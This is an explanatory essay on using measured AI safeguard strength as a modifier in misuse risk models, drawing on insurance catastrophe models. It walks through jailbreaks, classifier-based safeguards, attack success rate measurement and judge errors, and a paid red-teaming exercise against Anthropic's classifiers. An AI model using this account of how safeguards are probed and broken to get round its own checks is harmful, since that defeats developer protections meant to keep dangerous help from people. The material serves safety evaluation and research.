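# Safeguard strength as a vulnerability modifier in AI risk models

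## What is a vulnerability modifier, and which AI safeguards might it describe?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that insurers and their regulators use to estimate what storms, earthquakes and floods will cost. The model uses a curve to convert the strength of an event at a given address into expected damage to the building there. A vulnerability modifier is a factor or shift that a modeller applies to that curve to account for a known feature of the building, such as storm shutters or construction under a modern code. If two houses on a street face the same wind, the modifier lowers the expected damage to the one with shutters.

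Quantitative models of AI misuse estimate the harm that people could do with the help of an AI system, for instance in a cyberattack or an attempt to make a weapon. Developers put safeguards in and around their systems to prevent such help, and some safeguards are much stronger than others. Measured safeguard strength might therefore be used to adjust the harm estimated by a misuse model, as construction type and building code are used to adjust the losses estimated by a property model. Nobody appears to have published a safeguard modifier fitted to actual losses. Property modellers have used theirs for decades, so buildings are a better example for learning what a modifier is and how one can mislead.

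### From hazard to loss

Insurers once estimated catastrophe losses by averaging past ones. Hurricane Andrew showed in 1992 how badly this method could fail. The storm caused $20 billion in insured losses and drove several insurers into insolvency, according to *Catastrophe Models Property*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The industry then turned to simulation to estimate losses.

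The simulation starts with hazard. The modeller builds a catalogue of thousands of plausible events, each with a size, path and annual rate, and computes each event's footprint, which is the wind speed or ground shaking at every place it touches. The second input is exposure, the insurer's list of properties with their locations, values, physical characteristics and policy terms. The vulnerability module calculates expected damage from the intensity at each property. A financial module then applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to convert damage into insured loss.

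The usual measure of damage is the mean damage ratio, which the catastrophe modeling company Verisk defines as the expected repair cost divided by the cost of rebuilding the whole structure. The ratio can exceed 1 because repairing a badly damaged structure sometimes costs more than replacing it. A vulnerability curve plots this ratio against hazard intensity.

In an invented example, a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild, and a simulated hurricane brings a wind at which the curve gives a mean damage ratio of 0.15. The expected repair bill is $60,000. If the owner bears the first $8,000, the insurer expects to pay about $52,000 (the exact figure would differ slightly, because a real model applies the deductible to a distribution of possible damage). If the hurricane has an annual rate of 1 in 200, it adds about $260 to the insurer's expected annual loss. Adding up these contributions for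 every event in the catalogue gives the average annual loss, which feeds into premiums. Ranking the simulated losses by size gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows, for example, the loss an insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding in a year.

NAIC notes that modellers have since applied the method to liability claims, terrorism and cyber-attacks. So there is precedent for using it where the hazard is partly a human opponent.

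### The building features that set the curve

Four primary characteristics largely determine a building's vulnerability: construction class, occupancy, height and year built. Construction class is the material and structural system. Occupancy is the use of the building, which affects contents and repair costs, so a restaurant and a warehouse with identical frames cost different amounts to repair. Height matters because tall buildings respond differently from short ones to both wind and shaking.

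The number of combinations of building characteristics grows quickly. Hazus, the free loss-estimation software of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists 36 building types in its earthquake model, from light wood frames to mobile homes, many of them split into low-rise, mid-rise and high-rise versions. Porter (2009) counted 128 combinations of type, height and code era in an earlier edition. A single commercial model can have tens of thousands of damage functions, according to The Actuary's *Insights*. Modellers also keep revising these functions. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, reported that the largest loss changes in version 23 of the Moody's RMS hurricane model came from revised vulnerability for certain occupancies, including apartment buildings, hotels and schools.

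Year built is useful mainly as a proxy for how a building was constructed. An insurer rarely knows how a builder fastened a roof or reinforced a column, but it knows the year and the location, which together indicate which building code was in force. Hazus makes the code explicit through design levels that run from Pre-Code, for buildings with no seismic design, through Low-, Moderate- and High-Code to two newer levels for the most hazardous areas. FEMA's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) explains that users typically have to infer the level from building type, seismic zone and occupancy. They can then look up the curve in a table. The US Geological Survey's *Selecting Model Building Type and Code Era* describes how its ShakeCast system, which estimates earthquake damage at particular facilities, adds a letter for the code level to the building type and uses the result to find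 the numbers that define the curve.

The stand-in is imperfect. Verisk points out that a state can adopt a code quickly while training, staffing and money hold back its use on building sites, and that several jurisdictions in Mississippi require no code at all. A year of construction therefore records the rules on paper, and only indirectly the nails in the roof. (Insurers also use grades of how well a community enforces its code.)

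Insurers that have the information can refine their estimates using secondary characteristics. Two common ones for hurricanes are roof shape and opening protection. A hip roof, which slopes down on all four sides, generally fares better in high wind than a gable roof, which has flat triangular ends. Opening protection means shutters or impact-resistant glass, and it can prevent losses well beyond the cost of the windows. Wei, Pinelli and Gurley (2023), in *Component-based hurricane vulnerability model for mid/high-rise commercial residential buildings*, note that damage to interiors and contents can exceed 60% of the insured loss from a hurricane. In their model, rain enters through small defects around windows and doors until the wind peaks. Any openings that break do so at the peak, and water then also pours through the breaches, soaks ceilings and floors, and seeps down to the storeys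 below. Protecting the openings prevents most of this water damage, though some rain still enters through the defects.

A modifier is also specific to one peril. Heavy roof tiles, common in Japan, resist uplift from typhoon winds but increase the load on the house in an earthquake, so they lower its vulnerability curve for wind and raise its curve for earthquakes.

### One building at two code levels

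Engineers often work with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building reaches a stated damage state at each level of intensity. This is a different object from the vulnerability curve: one gives a probability, the other an expected share of value. A modeller gets from the first to the second by attaching a repair cost to each damage state. GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, part of the software documentation of the Global Earthquake Model Foundation, gives what it describes as the most widely used form in earthquake engineering. In slightly simplified notation:

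P(failure at x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/β)

Here x is the hazard intensity, and θ is the median capacity, the intensity at which the probability of failure is one half. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the middle of a bell curve into a probability between 0 and 1. β measures spread. When β is small, the curve rises steeply around θ, so almost nothing fails below θ and almost everything fails above it. A large β makes the rise gradual.

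FEMA publishes both parameters for mid-rise concrete frames, which are buildings of four to seven storeys whose beams and columns resist the sideways load. "Extensive" structural damage is the third of its four damage states. The median capacity for that state is a peak ground acceleration of 0.73 g for High-Code buildings and 0.26 g for Pre-Code ones, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Both have a β of 0.64.

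Take shaking of 0.4 g. For the Pre-Code building, ln(0.4/0.26) is 0.43; dividing by 0.64 gives 0.67, and Φ(0.67) is about 0.75. For the High-Code building, ln(0.4/0.73) is −0.60; dividing gives −0.94, and Φ(−0.94) is about 0.17. The same sum at other intensities gives this:

| Peak ground acceleration | Pre-Code: probability of extensive damage or worse | High-Code: same | Gap (percentage points) |
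|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 g | 7% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.2 g | 34% | 2% | 32 |
| 0.4 g | 75% | 17% | 58 |
| 0.8 g | 96% | 56% | 40 |
| 1.6 g | 99.8% | 89% | 11 |
| 3.2 g | over 99.9% | 99% | 1 |

The code makes the most difference at intermediate levels of shaking, with the widest gap between the two buildings near 0.44 g. A weak tremor seriously damages neither building, and violent enough shaking wrecks both.

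That is true of the gap in percentage points, but not of the ratio. At 0.1 g the Pre-Code building is about 70 times as likely as the High-Code one to suffer extensive damage. This matters for annual losses because weak events are much more frequent than strong ones. Suppose, with invented rates, that a town feels 0.1 g once in 20 years, 0.4 g once in 200 and 1.6 g once in 5,000. Multiplying each rate by the probability in the table and adding the results gives an annual chance of extensive damage of about 0.73% for the Pre-Code building and 0.11% for the High-Code one, a factor of nearly 7. In a town with the same weak tremors, but where the two stronger kinds of shaking are ten times rarer, the chances are 0.38% and 0.015%, a factor of about 25, even though the buildings are the same. A modifier for annual loss therefore depends on both the building and the hazard it faces, and a modeller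 who applies one town's modifier to another without checking can get the wrong answer.

The ratio between the medians also depends on the axis. FEMA offers the ground-acceleration curves as guidance, but the Hazus software does not currently use them. It first calculates how far the building sways, then applies fragility curves to that displacement. On those curves, the medians for the same frame and damage state are 9.0 inches for High-Code and 4.8 inches for Pre-Code, a ratio of 1.9, compared with 2.8 on the acceleration axis. The older building also responds differently to a given earthquake, and Hazus counts that part of the code's effect in the earlier step. Both ratios are correct, but either one means little unless its axis is given.

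For the acceleration curves, FEMA's β combines 0.4 for uncertainty about the damage threshold with 0.5 for variation in the ground motion (√(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64). The first term is largely ignorance about the building, and the second is largely variability in the world. FEMA considers it impractical to separate these two kinds of spread, so it combines them into a single number. It also cautions that the curves predict average damage to large groups of buildings, and that nobody should rely on them for a particular building without an engineer's confirmation.

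A modifier changes the damage estimate most in the middle of the curve, where small errors in intensity also distort it most. Verisk puts the error of even the best wind instruments at 5–10%, and estimates that this can lead to an error of 50–100% in the damage.

### Scaling the damage or moving the curve

A modifier can act in two ways, and Hazus contains both. It can multiply the height of the damage curve by the same factor at every intensity, or it can shift the curve along the intensity axis so that the same damage requires a stronger event.

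Its scaling example concerns earthquakes that make the ground sink. For buildings on shallow foundations, FEMA assumes a 10% chance of extensive or complete damage when the ground settles by 2 inches, and 50% at 10 inches. If the building stands on deep foundations such as piles, the user divides the probability by 10, giving 1% and 5%. If the ground spreads sideways, piles help much less, and the divisor is 2.

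For the shifting kind, look at light wood-frame houses. Hazus has two design levels above High-Code, Very High-Code and Severe-Code. The median displacement for each damage state is 1.15 times the High-Code value at the first of these levels and 1.25 times at the second, and β stays the same. In the formula, a shift by a factor k replaces θ with kθ, which has a convenient reading: the stronger building at intensity x is as likely to fail as the weaker one at x/k. In the concrete-frame example k is about 2.8, so a High-Code frame at 0.4 g has the same chance of extensive damage as a Pre-Code frame at about 0.14 g. (A feature can also change β, and in many Hazus displacement curves the Pre-Code buildings have a wider spread as well as a lower median.)

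Scaling and shifting modifiers differ most at high intensities. If deep foundations divide the probability of failure by 10, it never rises above 10%, however far the ground sinks. With a shift, a high enough intensity always causes failure. Scaling therefore suits a feature that fully protects some buildings, while shifting suits one that makes every building harder to break. I expect most physical reinforcement to do the latter.

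 Reinforcement of a frame or a roof is plainly of that sort, since a strong enough event defeats any of it.

Modellers can express a shift as a scaling factor, but each factor applies at only one intensity. Suppose, for illustration, that repairs cost 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of replacement value in the four damage states. With FEMA's medians for all four states, the mean damage ratio of the concrete frame at 0.1 g is about 7% for Pre-Code and 1% for High-Code. The ratios are 62% and 15% at 0.4 g, and 99% and 70% at 1.6 g. The factor that converts Pre-Code damage to High-Code damage is therefore about 0.15 at 0.1 g, 0.25 at 0.4 g and 0.71 at 1.6 g. In this example, the code would cut damage by about three quarters at 0.4 g, but by about 85% at 0.1 g and only 29% at 1.6 g.

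Many of these published numbers rest on judgement. FEMA states that no relationship is available between ground displacement and the likelihood of severe building damage, and that its assumptions came from engineering judgement. Parts of the code effect also rest on judgement. Hazus assumes that a Pre-Code building reaches each damage state at 80% of the sideways drift at which a Low-Code building of the same type would reach it. Property modellers can correct such guesses. Verisk says it starts with engineering analysis, published research and damage surveys, then revises the curves as claims data come in, which happens much faster for hurricanes than for earthquakes. Researchers can also compare losses on houses built before and after a change of code.

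### The safeguards around an AI model

Refusal training changes the AI model itself. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on example conversations, rewarding answers that decline harmful requests and answers that help with innocent requests on similar subjects. This produces a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Refusal behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model has it. Anyone who has a copy and can train it further can change that behaviour, so refusal training protects a model on the developer's own servers better than one whose weights are public.

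Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen the conversation. A developer can add them to a finished model, much as an owner can add shutters to a finished house. The input classifier checks what the user sends. The output classifier checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Each scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks it. A stricter setting catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate questions from students, doctors and security staff. When a model has classifiers, a jailbreak has to get past them as well as the model's own refusals. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Someone attempting a complicated project needs answers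 to many questions, and a universal jailbreak lets them break the safeguards once instead of at every question.

Monitoring with account bans works over a longer period. Automated systems search usage records for signs of misuse, including patterns visible only across several exchanges, and people or other software review what they flag. The developer can then warn the user, close the account or inform the authorities. Some of the help may already have reached the user by then, so monitoring is most useful against projects that take weeks and least useful when one answer is enough. A determined user may also return under a new account, and the developer cannot monitor copies of the model that people run on their own hardware.

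Identity checks control who gets access. They may require a phone number, payment card or government document, or confirmation that the user works at an institution with a legitimate need. They don't change the model's answers, but they make bans harder to evade because a banned person cannot simply register again. Developers also use them to give vetted specialists, such as a company's security testers, help that the safeguards deny to everyone else. The check then matters a good deal, because anyone who steals or borrows a vetted account gets the wider access too.

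## Which part of an AI risk model does a safeguard change?

The main problem with comparing safeguards to strong walls is that a wall is part of the building the storm hits, whereas a safeguard is part of the AI system through which harm reaches someone else. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, the hospital owns neither the chatbot nor its safeguards, and it may never learn which chatbot the criminal used.

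Safeguard strength does not fit the usual definition of vulnerability in risk assessment. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance v1.1.1*, part of a reference work on cyber security, defines exposure as the parts of a system that are open to attackers, and vulnerability as the attributes of those parts that attackers could target, such as hardware flaws or staff who are easy to deceive. A chatbot's refusals are not an attribute of the hospital under attack, so an insurer cannot record them for the hospital the way it can record shutters for a house.

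A safeguard is more like a levee than a wall. A levee lowers the water that reaches every house behind it, so a flood modeller can count it as part of the hazard before applying any vulnerability curve. A safeguard likewise changes the attacks that reach all potential victims, and if it fails, it fails for all of them at once.

### One attempt, three places to put the safeguard

A modeller still has to decide which part of the calculation the safeguard changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management research organisation SaferAI, multiplies four factors to get the expected annual loss from one type of attack: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

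In an invented scenario, people with little skill try to extort money from small firms. Without AI, they make 20 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which gives 1 success. With an unprotected AI model, they make 40 attempts and 15% succeed, which gives 6. Damage per success stays the same, so successes can stand in for losses, and the uplift (the risk added by the AI system) is 5 successes a year. The developer then adds a safeguard that keeps 80% of these people from getting any useful help from the model.

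A would-be attacker may drop the plan at the sign-up page because the developer wants an identity document and could report him to the police. A modeller who puts the safeguard at this stage lowers the number of attempts but treats the remaining ones as no less dangerous. The safeguard's effect here is deterrence, which depends on what would-be attackers believe about the effort and the danger. A weak safeguard that people fear might deter more of them than a strong one that nobody has heard of. Tests in which paid experts try to break a safeguard give little evidence about deterrence, since they only involve people who have already decided to try.

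Suppose he signs up anyway. The model refuses his dangerous requests, and he ends up with little more than a search engine would have given him. The safeguard has lowered the capability that reaches him, which changes every factor that depends on AI help. He is less likely to launch an attack, and less likely to succeed if he does.

The attacker may instead go ahead with poor tools and fail where better tools would have worked. A modeller who assumes this keeps the number of attempts at 40 and lowers only the chance that each succeeds. This assumption fits committed attackers, who would try no matter how much help they got.

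The same safeguard produces different results depending on where it is placed in the risk model. In the table, people who get no help from the AI behave as they would have without it.

| Where the safeguard enters | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| AI system, no safeguard | 40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Number of attempts | 24 | 15% | 3.6 |
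| Capability reaching the user | 24 | 8.3% | 2.0 |
| Chance of success | 40 | 7% | 2.8 |

Capability looks like the best default. It is what most safeguard tests come closest to measuring, namely how much help gets through. It also fits SaferAI's results, in which none of the four factors consistently drives the uplift and AI help raises different ones in different scenarios. (Those results deserve some caution. Human experts estimated the uplift for one of the nine scenarios, and language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the rest.)

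### How double counting arises

A modeller can count the same safeguard more than once, because it can act at the sign-up page, in the conversation and during the attack. In the example, applying a factor of 0.2 once cuts the uplift from 5 successes to 1. If the modeller multiplies attempts by 0.2 because most people give up, and then multiplies the chance of success by 0.2 because the model refuses most requests, the combined factor is 0.04 and the uplift falls to 0.2 successes. The same safeguard then appears to stop 96% of the added harm instead of 80%.

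This is a mistake because the 80% already included everyone who failed to get help, for whatever reason, so the extra factor counts the same barrier twice. A modeller can use two factors if the second describes only people who passed the first barrier. If the identity check puts off half of the people and refusals stop 60% of the rest, the share who get help is 0.5 × 0.4, which is again 0.2.

SaferAI has a rule for this, though it was written for the steps of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) avoids any step whose ways of failing repeat those of an earlier step. The cyber models sometimes leave out the attacker's evasion of defences, or set its success to 100%, because the probabilities of other steps already reflect it.

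The opposite procedure, averaging each factor separately, causes a subtler error. The 24 attempts and the 7% chance of success in the table multiply to about 1.7, but the correct figure is 2.0, because separate averages ignore the fact that people who get help both try more often and succeed more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, which does not model the connection between the number of attackers and the probability of success, even though more people might try when success is more likely.

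Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, avoid the problem by measuring every safeguard in the same unit, the time it adds for the attacker. They hold the number of attempts fixed, so a person who gives up after weeks of blocked requests counts as a failed attempt. When suspicious requests would get a tester banned, the tester keeps the account but has time added to their score. A separate test of how hard it is to get a new account determines how much.

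### The precedent in information security

Security analysts faced a similar problem before AI safeguards existed. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) is a standard for estimating information risk, usually in money. It multiplies the frequency of threat events (actions that could cause a loss) by the probability that an event causes a loss. Analysts long called this probability vulnerability. The latest version of the standard calls it susceptibility, which avoids confusion with software flaws, also known as vulnerabilities. In an example from the institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, a malicious insider acts once in ten years and has a 25% chance of causing a loss, so the loss occurs once in 40 years.

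Susceptibility depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the resistance of the controls. FAIR puts both on a percentile scale, where capability is the attacker's rank among all attackers. A control rated between 70% and 90% should repel everyone below that range and nobody above it. Suppose that a group of attackers lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles, that a hospital's defences are rated 70% to 90%, and that every value in each range is equally likely. A random attacker from the group then has a 2.5% chance of beating the defences. If AI help moves the group up ten percentiles, the chance rises to 22.5%. A safeguard that keeps four-fifths of the group at their old level lowers the average chance to 6.5%. In this model, the safeguard limits the attackers' capability and leaves the hospital's resistance unchanged.

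An analyst can also treat the AI system as the asset under attack. The safeguard is then the resistance, and the loss occurs when someone obtains help the developer meant to withhold. This version fits the word "vulnerability" much better, but the loss is only an intermediate event, so the analyst needs another model to connect it to harm at the hospital.

FAIR also separates deterrence from resistance. The probability that a rational attacker acts depends on the value, effort and risk the attacker perceives, and FAIR counts it as part of the frequency of threat events. A safeguard can therefore appear twice in a FAIR analysis, once for deterring attackers and once for stopping those who try. This is not double counting as long as the deterrence estimate covers everyone who might attack and the resistance estimate covers only those who do.

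If AI improves all attackers equally, their percentile rankings stay the same. The analyst then has to lower the hospital's resistance rating to show the added danger, even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

### Safeguards in published AI risk models

SaferAI's cyber models have no parameter for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). They write that they could add a multiplicative factor for "capability accessibility", the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They left it out because even leading models could still be jailbroken, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities anyway.

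That was a fair simplification in 2025, but it is ageing. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reports that safeguards now vary greatly by company and type of risk, with some hardened and others quick and cheap to break. A single assumption of full access no longer describes all of them. (It also notes that someone stopped by one model could turn to another, which limits what any one developer's modifier can promise.)

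The safeguard factor should multiply only the uplift. If it multiplied the whole loss, a perfect safeguard would reduce the invented scenario to zero successes, even though the attackers could still manage one without AI. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk with current AI was lower than without it, so the factor would make safeguards appear to raise the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the simulated experts, who expected current tools to hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline data.

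Clymer and colleagues include safeguards explicitly in their model, which estimates the change in risk from the measured time it takes to get around them. The model covers a hypothetical developer, AI assistants that run on the developer's own servers, and novices with less than $30,000. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Models of biological risk tend to treat safeguards as a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several specified capabilities, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the study.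 *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to the baseline with mitigations in place. Those mitigations combined safeguards on the AI models with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so the forecast gives no separate modifier for the AI safeguards. Nobody can yet check these forecasts against events.

Later work has moved towards including the conditions under which a developer releases a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse and calls for explicit modelling of those conditions, but finds the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. Release conditions matter for a modifier because how well a safeguard works may depend on the model and on how the developer makes it available, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse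 Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. For example, refusal training deserves much less credit when users can download the model.

### The case for resilience instead

The true counterpart of construction quality is arguably the resilience of the people and systems that AI-assisted attackers might hit. A hospital with patched software and tested backups resembles a house with shutters. In both cases, the protection belongs to the party that suffers the loss, and an insurer can inspect it and eventually use claims to estimate how much it reduces losses. The hospital's protections also work whichever AI model the attacker uses, or if the attacker uses none.

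Clymer and colleagues treat resilience as a separate part of their model, where it lowers either the harm from a successful attempt or the underlying probability of success. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents resilience as an alternative to safeguards and gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, as in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

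In the invented scenario, suppose small firms improve their defences enough to halve every attacker's chance of success. Successful attacks fall from 6 to 3 a year with an unprotected AI model, and from 1 to 0.5 without AI. The safeguard alone prevents more AI-assisted successes, reducing the total from 6 to 2, but it could never reduce the total below the 1 success expected without AI. Together, the two measures leave 1 success a year.

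The resilience argument is right that, if "vulnerability" keeps its property-insurance meaning, resilience should modify the vulnerability curve and a safeguard should modify the attack that arrives. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave safeguards out. A developer deciding whether to release a model controls its safeguards but has little control over the world's backups, and hardening millions of victims takes time. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, so they also left new defences out of their models. Some defences belong to neither the victim nor the developer. A company that screens DNA orders, for example, is not a likely victim and does not run the AI model, so neither kind of modifier describes it well.

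### Harms that the modifier leaves out

A safeguard modifier does not apply to misuse of an open-weight copy whose safeguards someone has removed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tests how AI models handle hazardous biology questions, found the strongest protections in a handful of highly capable closed models. SecureBio adds that such protections offer little practical security if equally capable and permissive open-weight models exist. Only 3% of 375 specialised biological tools surveyed have any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report of that name. A modeller would have to enter misuse through open-weight copies and unprotected biological tools separately, with no reduction for safeguards.

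The safeguard modifier also doesn't cover stolen weights, a model that a government builds for its own attackers, or harm from help that no safeguard would withhold because each request looks innocent. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to cause great harm, since the developer may have no time to react. If an AI system causes harm by accident or by acting against its operator's wishes, with no malicious user involved, there is no misuse attempt for any of the three placements to modify.

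## How is refusal robustness measured, and can an attack success rate serve as a modifier?

A modeller who treats a safeguard as a limit on the help that reaches users needs to know how much still gets through. Testers usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a stated set of attacks gets answered within a stated budget. A model that answers 20 of 100 harmful requests under attack scores 20%. This rate can't simply be used as the 0.2 in the extortion scenario, because it measures the share of requests answered, while the 0.2 is the share of people the safeguard left with useful help. Testers can also change the rate a lot without changing the model.

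### What fixes the number

An attack success rate depends partly on which requests the tester chooses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published set of 160 prompts meant to break AI companies' usage policies. The models in the original study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak, but some of the prompts did not clearly violate a policy. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten prompts on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

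FAR.AI took more care over this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which uses 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives, and outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

FAR.AI generated 1,000 random combinations of publicly known attack techniques, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Against the model Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the handmade ones (77%) were universal in at least one domain. The model, the requests and the marking were the same for both sets. Neither set adapted to the model's replies, because FAR.AI postponed such attacks due to their cost. *Risk Under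 Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that scored near-perfectly against fixed attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them.

The number of tries is easier to overlook. Suppose a model never answers 60 out of 100 harmful requests. On each try, it has a 1% chance of answering any of another 30, and a 20% chance of answering any of the last 10.

| Tries per request | Expected attack success rate |
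|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 392 | 39% |

The model is the same in every row. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% was based on 392 responses per request and the 31% on one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sampled 50 responses to each of a set of unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, although with a somewhat different judge.

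Allowing a fixed number of tries also obscures how many an attack needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues observe that if one model complies on the first try and another on the tenth, both have a 100% attack success rate in a test that allows ten.

Finally, testers must decide which answers count as successful attacks. Because there are thousands of answers to mark, they usually have another language model, called the judge, score them, and they set the threshold an answer must reach. FAR.AI's judge gives each answer three scores: how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An attack succeeds only if all three scores clear their thresholds.

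### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag a harmless reply as a successful attack, which is a false positive, or pass over a real jailbreak, which is a false negative. When a tester takes one answer per request, the rate the judge reports is on average:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

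FAR.AI checked its judge against 600 responses labelled by its own staff. The judge flagged 8 of the 354 responses that were not jailbreaks, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the 246 that were, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. Correcting for both error rates changes an observed attack success rate of 20% to (0.20 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 24%.

That answer assumes the judge errs as often in the new test as it did on the labelled sample, which is doubtful because of how FAR.AI drew the sample. It took 400 of the 600 responses from two weakly protected models and balanced them between responses the judge had flagged and responses it had not. Every missed jailbreak is an unflagged response, so a sample with too few unflagged responses overstates the share of jailbreaks the judge catches.

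The size of the effect follows from FAR.AI's counts. In those 400 responses, 188 of the 194 flagged ones were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones. If the judge flags 20 of 100 responses in a new test, and each group contains real jailbreaks at the same rate as in the sample, then about 19 of the 20 flagged responses and 23 of the 80 unflagged ones are real jailbreaks. The true rate is then about 42% rather than 24%.

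The 42% may be too high for a well-protected model. FAR.AI also randomly sampled 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no jailbreak that the judge had missed. To correct a rate properly, a tester would have people label a random sample of responses from the same test, or reweight the balanced sample to match that test.

When attacks rarely succeed, false positives make up most of the measured successes. The judge flagged two of the 100 GPT-5.5 responses, but neither was a jailbreak, so the actual success rate in that sample was zero, not 2%. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge has a 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each reply and a tester collects 100 replies per request, about 90% of the requests that the model always refused will show at least one "success", assuming the errors are independent.

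The human labels are also uncertain. The labellers were experienced testers but not subject specialists. FAR.AI checked their work by re-examining only the 84 responses on which the labellers and the judge had disagreed, so the check could only lower the measured error. Before that check, the two rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it catches 76% of the jailbreaks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, while on the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Error rates can differ between domains too. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cyber, so the same observed rate can reflect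 different true rates in the two domains. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

### Paid attackers against Anthropic's classifiers

Paying people to break a safeguard is closer to real misuse than replaying a fixed list of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. To build the safeguard, Anthropic's researchers wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate example conversations from the rules, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the examples.

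Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and 183 actively participated. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a Claude model without safeguards gave. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

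None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report got more than five. Over 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

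This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which Sharma and colleagues call impractical. They then built a version that needed less compute, with new rules covering chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase was measured on the second version, not on the prototype that people had attacked for thousands of hours. The Decoder reported that someone got through all eight levels of a public demonstration in February 2025 within six days.

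Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four generations of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The main change is an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the question. They also use a different unit, the high-risk vulnerability, which is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

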